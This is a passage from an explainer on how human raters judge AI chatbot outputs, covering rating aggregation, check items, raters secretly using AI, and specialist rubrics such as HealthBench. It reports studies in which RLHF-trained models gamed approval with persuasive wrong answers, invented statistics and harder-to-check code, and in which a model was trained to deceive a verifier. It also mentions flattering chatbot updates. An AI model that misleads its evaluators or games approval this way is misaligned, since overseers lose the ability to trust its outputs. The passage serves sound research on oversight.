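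The method works well when bad raters make separate mistakes but badly when they make the same ones, because it treats each answer as independent evidence. If the first step is a majority vote, the method counts all the nurse's correct flags on wrong doses as false alarms and lowers her weight. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that better estimates of the error rates do not solve this. In its example, two of three AI annotators tend to make the same mistakes, and the method picks the wrong label even with the correct error rates for all three.

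Two other assumptions matter for safety. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes raters behave the same way throughout. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model also doesn't account for some outputs being harder than others. So a rater who is excellent at spotting hate speech may get the same high weight when she judges a drug dose.

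The method also needs a lot of data. According to *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012), it has to estimate (J × K + 1) × (K − 1) separate values for J raters and K possible scores. For 100 raters and a seven-point scale, that is 4,206 values. Scoring harm as yes or no reduces the number to 201, but a rater's catch rate still can't be estimated precisely if she has seen only three harmful outputs.

Developers can reduce these problems by starting from reference labels instead of a majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels this way to combine the answers of two AI classifiers. When judges agree, *JABER* (2026) instead allows for both a correct label and a shared bias, and updates these two possibilities as more judgments come in. But no calculation can work out the right dose from the answers if none of the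 people or programs involved can identify it.

### What disagreement can reveal

All the methods so far treat disagreement between raters as a sign that somebody made a mistake. This is right for a question about a drug dose, but raters may disagree about whether a joke is humiliating because they have had different experiences.

In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people without specialised knowledge to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. Most of the images came from prompts that other people had designed to provoke harmful results. The raters scored harm from 0 to 4 and chose from categories such as bias, violence and sexual content. They also left 5,372 optional comments, and in many of these they mentioned harms outside the categories. One rater worried that an image could be traumatic for women who had experienced sexual harassment at work. Another saw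 a child hanging off a rail or roof and thought the child could fall.

Scores also differed by raters' race and gender. When asked how harmful they personally found the images, Black raters gave an average of 1.09 and white raters 0.70, while women gave 0.98 and men 0.77. All groups thought other people would find the images more harmful than they did, but this gap was larger among men than among women. This result barely changed when Wang and colleagues left out 350 images with sexual or gender-related content, so women were probably not just reacting to images of women.

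The best argument for keeping lay raters even where specialists are available is that chatbot users come from every background, and a small panel of experts can't represent them all. A toxicologist, for example, can tell whether a dose is lethal but has no special insight into which images would frighten an assault survivor.

A majority vote discards much of this information. Suppose 100 people rate a reply, and ten of them belong to a group that the reply insults. Six of those ten flag it as harmful, but only two of the other ninety do. The reply passes by 92 votes to 8, and a developer who sees only the final verdict won't know that most raters from the insulted group considered it harmful.

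But some raters disagree because they misread the question or clicked carelessly, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to distinguish these errors from sincere differences of opinion. Comparisons between groups can also depend on the measure used. Latino raters in DICES agreed with one another most by one measure, while white raters did by two others. And with ten people in a group, two or three careless answers can look like a shared view.

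Written comments help check raters, because a rater who can explain what is wrong with a reply is less likely to have clicked at random. Comments take time to write, though, and a third of the raters in the image study never left one. Developers should at least keep the individual scores, so that someone can later check what each rater flagged.

The image study also found that an obvious harm can distract raters from others. Some raters concentrated on nudity and paid less attention to stereotypes or violence in the same image. Wang and colleagues suggest asking raters for a primary and a secondary concern. This would help with chatbot replies too, since a rater who has marked a reply down for its patronising tone may feel she has finished assessing it.

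### Check items

A check item is an output with a reference label that the developer hides among a rater's ordinary tasks. If the rater passes a check item containing a wrong dose, the developer can count a miss. Unlike measures of agreement, check items can expose a mistake that every rater makes. If 95 out of 100 raters pass the wrong dose, the developer learns that the workforce as a whole tends to miss this error. The check works only if someone who knows the right dose wrote the item.

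A fair test needs acceptable check items as well as harmful ones, or a rater could get a perfect score by flagging everything. It also needs more than a couple of harmful items, because a rater who misses 40% of harmful outputs has a 36% chance of catching both if the test contains only two.

Raters can game check items if they learn to recognise them. When the harmful items are all blatant, such as bomb instructions among cover letters, a rater can skim for blatant harm and ignore everything else. She can also warn her colleagues about items she has seen. The developer therefore has to keep writing new items that look like ordinary outputs, for instance a warm, well-organised reply with one wrong number. This takes skill and is probably the method's main drawback.

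AI tools can also pass many simple checks. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave three commercial chatbots a reading-comprehension question from their online survey, and all three answered it correctly. Yet only 67% of the participants they suspected of using AI got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think that some of the suspected participants used AI only for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. Such checks therefore still catch some cheats, but they would miss someone who used AI for every question.

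A check item with a wrong label, such as one based on Meta's rules on romantic messages to children, penalises the raters who get it right. Raters should be able to dispute a label, and when many good raters fail the same item, someone should review the item before blaming the raters.

Some projects instead screen raters by their behaviour. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This takes little effort and removes people who aren't trying, but it can't detect careful raters who don't know the facts needed to judge an output, such as the correct dose of a drug.

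### Second reviewers and adjudicators

Many rating projects also pay people to review other raters' work. A reviewer can correct only the mistakes in the outputs she sees. If she sees only flagged outputs, she can remove false alarms but won't find outputs that raters should have flagged and didn't.

Reviewers therefore work well with the any-flag rule. In the earlier example with 100,000 outputs, at least one of three independent raters flagged 94 harmful outputs and 14,248 acceptable ones. Suppose a slower and better-qualified reviewer reads all the flagged outputs, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the others. She would confirm about 84 harmful outputs and 142 acceptable ones. Both figures are better than the majority rule's, and she would read only about one in seven of the original outputs. The gain shrinks if the raters tend to miss the same harmful outputs,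 because the reviewer never sees outputs that all three passed.

Adjudication usually means a third person decides when raters disagree. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier project by Weidinger and others in which raters justified their scores in writing and arbitrators reviewed disagreements to set the final labels. Wang and colleagues consider this an exception because most safety projects treat disagreement as noise.

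Reviewing mainly the outputs that raters disagree about can save a lot of work. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two models under attack. The evaluators all agreed on 928. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 replies that a human judge considered harmful, so someone who read only the disputed 11% would have found four-fifths of these replies. These evaluators were programs, and the only human judge was one of the researchers. The evaluators also used quite different definitions of harm, which probably made their disagreements more useful than those of raters who all follow one rubric.

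An adjudicator who reviews only disputes never sees unanimous mistakes. If three independent raters each catch 60% of harmful outputs, all three pass 6% of them. In the example with the wrong doses, all three pass a third. To find these mistakes, the adjudicator also needs to review a random sample of the outputs that everyone passed.

People can game reviews too, sometimes without meaning to. A reviewer who sees the first rater's score can save time by agreeing with it, so she should enter her own score first. Raters who lose money when a reviewer overrules them have a reason to guess what she wants, just as they do when paid to agree with their peers. Agreement after a discussion proves very little. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers who sorted survey answers by theme began with an agreement of 0.65, then resolved their differences and reported 100%. This is normal practice, but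 readers can judge how hard the task was only from the first figure.

Adjudicators also have to know enough to settle the dispute. Wan and colleagues found that a person with programming experience could tell whether a piece of code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. But training does not end all disputes, since even psychiatrists disagree about how to judge some replies.

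### Raters who use AI

All these controls assume that raters use their own judgment. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports that they don't always. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three said that colleagues used it "all the time" and that it was the surest way to get removed. Another shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

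Raters who use AI may all miss the same safety problems. If three raters each ask ChatGPT whether a reply is safe, their answers amount to something close to a single opinion, though the developer pays for three. If ChatGPT also wrote the reply, it may well miss its own mistake. AI might also help raters, for example by giving the right drug dose when they don't know it, and a developer can provide it openly. But if raters use it secretly, people analysing the ratings can't account for it.

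Estimates of how many crowd workers use AI to do their tasks vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI in a task that involved summarising texts. Chatbots are good at summarising, so this figure may not apply to other work. In surveys that Xu and Malkin ran in mid-2025, their tests suggested that 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk used AI, but only 8% on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research.

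The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), found much less AI use. The researchers compared 712,930 submissions with chat histories shared by the 408 Prolific workers who had made them, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

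These figures leave out other chatbots, which most of the workers also used. Rating work for AI companies may also differ from research surveys. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid tasks, so it could be more common in specialist rating work at $100 an hour. But if a few people account for most of the AI use there too, removing them would eliminate much of it.

AI-assisted submissions are difficult to detect. Workers got paid for 99.6% of the submissions in which they had used ChatGPT, almost exactly the same rate as for other submissions. They also got paid for all 60 of the identified assisted submissions in which the instructions explicitly banned AI and a payment decision had been made. About half of all assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's own detector checks only free text, and a rating alone doesn't show whether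 a person or ChatGPT chose it.

OpenAI's projects rely on human reviewers to catch AI use. An internal document that Cox obtained tells them, "Do not use AI detection tools, or AI yourself," because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern, looking for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must not tell raters what made them suspicious. Few researchers seem to trust detection tools either. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, only five had used a detection tool.

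Human judges help somewhat in detecting AI use, but they also make mistakes. Two judges in Xu and Malkin's study cleared 11 participants whose copying and pasting suggested AI use, and suspected six others who showed no such signs. Speed is a doubtful clue too. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers named unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. But suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than other participants, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

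A suspicion that a rater used AI, like a flag for harm, is much weaker evidence when the thing it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of AI-assisted work and wrongly suspects 5% of honest work. If raters use AI in 30% of tasks, 87% of her suspicions are correct. If they use it in 1% of tasks, only 14% are correct. A firm should therefore look at a rater's record over many tasks before dismissing them on such evidence.

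Preventing AI use has side effects too. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut its use by about half. But workers who were asked not to use AI wrote summaries containing fewer of the important keywords. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

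Some raters don't want to do the job well. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either choose answers at random or deliberately pick the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. Voting does limit the damage from one saboteur, and check items should expose someone who answers at random.

Check items could also help detect raters who rely on AI, if developers choose outputs whose faults current chatbots miss. A rater who copies a chatbot's verdicts would repeatedly fail these items, but so would an honest rater who doesn't know the subject. The developer would need to find out which was the case before dismissing anyone. Either way, it would know not to rely on that person's ratings for this kind of harm.

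## Wrong answers that convince raters

An honest, careful rater can still approve a wrong answer because it looks right. Training a chatbot on raters' approval (RLHF) can make such answers more common, because it discourages only the mistakes that raters notice.

### How training changes the errors that remain

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, 200 of them wrong, and raters approve every correct one. They miss 10% of the 120 errors that are easy to see and 90% of the 80 that are hard to see. Training then removes 90 of the easy-to-see errors, either by making those replies correct or by replacing the errors with ones that are hard to see.

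| | Before training | Training corrects 90 errors | Training hides 90 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 800 | 890 | 800 |
| Errors that are easy to see | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors that are hard to see | 80 | 80 | 170 |
| Replies that raters approve | 884 | 965 | 956 |
| Miss rate | 42% | 68% | 78% |

Approval rises by seven or eight percentage points whether training corrects the errors or hides them, so a developer who looks only at approval can't tell a better chatbot from a more persuasive one. Before training, raters approved 84 wrong replies. Afterward they approve 75 if training corrects the errors, even though their miss rate has gone up, and 156 if it hides them. To find out which has happened, the developer needs someone to check a sample of the approved replies more thoroughly.

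### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model went through this kind of training. They used two small models with about seven billion parameters each, one for reading-comprehension questions and one for programming.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reference labels came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests. Problems had 34 tests on average.

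Wen and colleagues recruited 35 evaluators through the freelance platform Upwork for the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. An average passage would take about fifteen minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so they could only search it for the relevant parts. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and no evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

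For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other was a general model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to build a similar reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This crude reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

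| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the miss rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed, as in the example where training hides errors. The researchers calculated the miss rate only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it didn't rise just because training had fixed the easy questions.

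After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators gave the wrong verdict more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so the evaluators hadn't become lazy. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of them made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

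Before RLHF, the evaluators already approved more than 40% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs. Training on approval made this problem worse, but evaluators would still approve many wrong answers if a developer stopped using RLHF.

Low pay can't be the whole explanation either. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial, dropping those who were very inaccurate, especially if they just agreed with the model. They halved the group of programmers in the same way. A reading evaluator earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, which at three minutes per verdict comes to $60 and $30 an hour. A student earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. These terms are better than many raters have, and they gave the evaluators good reason to try.

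### What made the wrong answers convincing

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often began by supporting one option and ended up defending the other, or cited invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In an answer about academic publishing, it made up a passage full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also quoted real sentences from the source text that seemed to support the wrong option, which could fool even people who checked the quotations.

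After RLHF, the programs changed in ways that made the students' usual checks less effective. Students often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual input, and the later programs contained less of it. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the later program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

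This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a confident argument with statistics raises it if raters don't check the statistics. In the fever medicine example, the model might give a wrong dose followed by an invented quotation from a paediatric guideline. A rater with 55 seconds left might well find that more reassuring than a correct dose with no source.

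*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that people evaluating answers from several language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its replies received the top satisfaction score, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. True but misleading statements are a particular problem for raters, because looking them up will confirm them.

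### Was the training realistic?

The reading experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the software cut each passage to less than a tenth of the average length during training. They used GPT-4o to compare the short and full versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the short one. The model being trained therefore usually had no way to work out the right answer. The reward model never received the passage at all, so it could not recognise a right answer either.

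When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also seems to depend on the older model or other details of the setup.

They repeated only one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model, and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming result may hold up better. The software cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of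 the effect.

In a reply printed with that version, Wen and colleagues say that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because a person with a few minutes can't check a long article either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since a rater who doesn't know the dose and has no time to look it up is in much the same position. It is a less convincing reason to hide most of the passage from the model that had to answer, and the original paper didn't mention the cuts.

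The evaluators had the passage and still approved many wrong answers before RLHF, and more afterwards. But the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces wrong answers that convince raters. The miss rate on reading questions rose by about 24 percentage points, and the increase would probably be smaller in a well-run project.

The dispute also suggests that training on approval is most dangerous when a model can't find the right answer, or when raters and reward models can't recognise it. A persuasive wrong answer then wins just as much approval as a right one. Otherwise, giving the right answer is usually the easiest way to win approval. A developer should therefore worry less about common questions that its chatbot reliably gets right, and more about questions at the limit of its ability that raters can't check.

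Chandna and colleagues accept that this incentive exists and say it has already misled people in real products, though those models were trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. A well-known example of the effect of user feedback is the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

Where a developer can check answers automatically, it could reward correctness instead of rater approval. Wen and colleagues tried this and tested the results on 160 of their questions. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the model's explanations weren't convincing. This is much better for safety than confident approval, because an unsure rater can pass the answer to someone else.

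Rewarding a model only for correctness can also make its answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on primary-school maths problems. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

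Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. They rewarded it in one role for correct solutions that convinced the small model, and in another for wrong solutions that convinced it. As training went on, contractors got better at judging the solutions written to be correct and worse at judging the ones written to deceive, whose flaws became fewer and subtler. This last finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

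The model trained to give checkable answers solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. A developer would have to accept this lower accuracy to get answers that raters can judge. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are easy to find in primary-school maths but much harder to find for medical or legal advice.

### How well lay people judge technical answers

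A typical generalist rater is more like the participants in studies of lay judgment than like a screened programmer. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates because they could follow technical explanations but probably couldn't check them. The participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. R1 is newer and much stronger than the models Wen and colleagues used. Each participant judged four correct and four wrong answers and earned an extra $0.25 for every correct verdict. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

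| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Answer and an argument that it was right | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

All five groups accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. Raters who saw arguments for and against did best, but each group gave only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so the differences in the middle column could be due to chance. Presenting both sides costs little, so it is worth testing with more people. Other ways of using AI to help raters may do better.

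Participants were poor judges of which explanations were useful. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. When they found the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their verdicts were right. A rubric that asks raters whether an explanation is clear and helpful may therefore reward explanations that mislead them.

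Among participants who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution were right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. Few participants knew the solution, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that specialists would catch errors that raters like these miss.

Medical advice is closer to the fever example. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 300 members of the public, using real questions from an online health platform. Four physicians had judged the accuracy of an older model's replies. Participants who didn't know the source found the low-accuracy replies about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' replies, and often said they would follow the advice. The replies didn't differ significantly in length, so length can't explain the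 result.

In this study, a reply was labeled low-accuracy if most of the physicians doubted it, so these replies weren't necessarily dangerous. Some of the doctors' replies were also hurried and full of typing errors, which made them easy to match. Still, a developer relying on the participants' ratings would have had little warning about the replies that worried the physicians.

Some researchers conclude that human supervision can't solve the problem. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about a 2024 paper in Nature, a co-author says that people rely too much on models and can't recognise wrong results. That claim is too general, because lay people catch some errors.

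In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot replies about five health problems, including a child with a high fever. Only 17% agreed that the wrong advice about the fever was accurate, and 71% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 11% to 36% across the five wrong replies. Whether a reply sounded confident or hesitant made little difference.

Many participants gave neutral answers, and the miss rate depends on how a developer counts them. If neutral answers count as flags, participants missed 23% of the wrong advice and wrongly flagged 25% of the accurate advice. If they count as passes, participants missed 42% of the wrong advice and wrongly flagged 14% of the accurate advice.

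These results are more encouraging than the others, but the study has weaknesses. The researchers decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician. They also had an AI tool write the inaccurate replies, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than those that remain after a developer has trained a chatbot on approval.

### Testing raters on the right errors

None of these studies measures how often professional raters miss harmful replies from a current chatbot. Wen and colleagues tested correctness, not harm, and a program can pass every test of correctness and still have a security flaw. They also did not test the same evaluators without a time limit, so we don't know how many of the mistakes extra time would have prevented. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) gives a partial answer for the same collection of reading questions, on which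 people with a time limit and an AI assistant did worse than the best team without a time limit.

Developers can plant errors to measure how often raters miss them, but this may make raters look better than they are. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic detector. It had worked almost perfectly on bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the errors left after RLHF.

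The chatbot's own mistakes make better check items, particularly those that raters approved and a slower check later exposed. The developer should collect new ones after each round of training, since raters who caught most of the old model's errors may miss more of the new one's. The main difficulty is finding these mistakes, which takes more time or knowledge than the raters had.

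## Review by specialists

Specialists can find mistakes that generalist raters don't have the knowledge to notice. A paediatrician, for example, can see that a warm, well-organised reply recommends double the safe dose of fever medicine for a child. But specialists are expensive and scarce, and on some questions they disagree a great deal.

### Three ways to use a specialist's time

A specialist can write the rubric that other people or programs apply, score outputs herself, or settle cases that other raters flag or dispute. Nobody seems to have measured which of these is the best use of a specialist's time, but a hypothetical example gives a rough idea.

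In the earlier example, three generalists read 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and can't recognise the wrong doses that make up a third of the harmful ones. A doctor who has 100 hours and needs five minutes per output can read 1,200.

| How the doctor spends 100 hours | Harmful outputs found with her help |
|---|---|
| Scoring 1,200 outputs at random | about 1 |
| Reviewing 1,200 of the 14,315 outputs that at least one generalist flagged | about 6 |
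| Writing a table of safe doses, with which generalists catch 90% of wrong doses | about 30 |

Writing the table is most useful because many raters can use it repeatedly. But they need extra time to look up each dose, and someone still has to separate their correct flags from their false alarms. The example also favours the rubric because safe doses can be listed in a table, whereas a psychiatrist can't write a table that settles whether a reply will comfort a suicidal person.

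Having specialists score randomly chosen outputs finds the fewest harms, but it can reveal harms that are missing from the rubric and that no rater flagged. It also helps specialists write better rubrics. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a project for pregnant women in India in which neither the engineers nor the medical experts knew at first what to test for. They worked out the criteria while discussing replies from early versions. One of the resulting rules, which a general medical rubric might well omit, forbids the chatbot to speculate about a fetus's sex.

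The project's partners also wrote 150 patient profiles and specified how urgently the chatbot should send each patient to a doctor. The chatbot escalated 78 of the 90 urgent cases and wrongly escalated 9 of the other 60. Ten of the 12 cases it missed needed care the same day rather than immediately. The developers can repeat this test after every change without asking the experts to label the profiles again.

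A developer should first have specialists score a varied sample and turn the faults they find into rules and checklist items. The specialists can then spend most of their time on flagged and disputed cases, and some on randomly chosen outputs.

### Rubrics written by physicians

In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians mainly write the rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the test, which contains 5,000 health conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* puts the number of rubric criteria at 48,000, or about ten per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion, so a developer can test a new chatbot without hiring the physicians again.

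Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment was about whether a reply met one of 34 criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgments were "met", this amounts to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.36.

OpenAI's own analysis found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. This is lower than the 77.5% implied by a disagreement rate of 22.5%, probably because OpenAI's measure gave equal weight to "met" and "not met" answers.

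The physicians' disagreement depended mostly on the individual case, not on a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in answers, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed somewhat more often about whether a reply should ask for more context (30%) or refer the user to emergency care (26%) than about whether it expressed the right amount of uncertainty (19%).

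Missing context and ambiguous questions multiplied the odds of disagreement by about two and a half, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement by giving physicians more information, such as the patient's age. The reduction would probably be small, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

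HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots, and at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of slides for health workers. Other researchers adopted the original HealthBench method for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models. Two separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians applied rubrics to the same kind of material, and agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven.

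### OpenAI's review with clinicians

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated different models' replies, and gave general advice. The company said the work had reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80%.

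OpenAI, not the clinicians, estimated this figure by applying its own written guides to recent conversations and comparing the new version of GPT-5 with the August 2025 version. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found a smaller improvement when they compared the new version with an older model, GPT-4o.

| Subject | OpenAI's estimate of the fall in undesired replies | Fall found by clinicians | Size of the clinicians' sample |
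|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 507 |

The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because they involve different conversations and different older models. They are also relative, so if clinicians objected to 40 of every 100 replies from GPT-4o, a 39% fall would still leave them objecting to about 24. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't publish the actual shares or say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

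OpenAI also chose the cases, which can make a new model look better than it is. It built the mental health test in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) around cases that its existing models handled badly. AI graders found that 27% of the August version's replies complied with the company's policy, compared with 93% of the October version's. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but never in the same ones. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 100%, although neither is safer. OpenAI warned that the test's error rates don't represent ordinary use.

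The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on how many replies they considered undesirable. With 74% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.48 if each clinician considers half of the replies undesirable, but only 0.19 if each considers a fifth undesirable.

The clinicians' review is reasonable evidence that the new model handled these conversations better than GPT-4o. It is much weaker evidence that the new model was safe. The announcement also doesn't include enough information for anyone outside OpenAI to check the size of the improvement.

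### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked much more closely at how specialists disagree. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or addiction, and collected 360 replies from four language models. After 90 minutes of training, three psychiatrists independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm, without knowing which model had written it.

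The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

ICC = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + remaining variation)

Variation between raters means that some are consistently stricter than others. The remaining variation includes disagreements about particular replies and careless mistakes. An ICC of 1 means that raters agree on the score for every reply, while an ICC near 0 means that scores depend more on the rater than on the reply. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

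The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.186 for the severity of possible harm. Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for each reply lay from their average. The distance was greatest for replies about hallucinations (0.602 points), followed by suicide (0.598) and self-harm (0.566), and smallest for ADHD (0.461). The researchers nevertheless describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, and seven of the ten most disputed replies did concern one or the other.

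These distances combine all eight factors, including empathy and disclaimers, so they don't show that the psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply to a suicidal person was dangerous.

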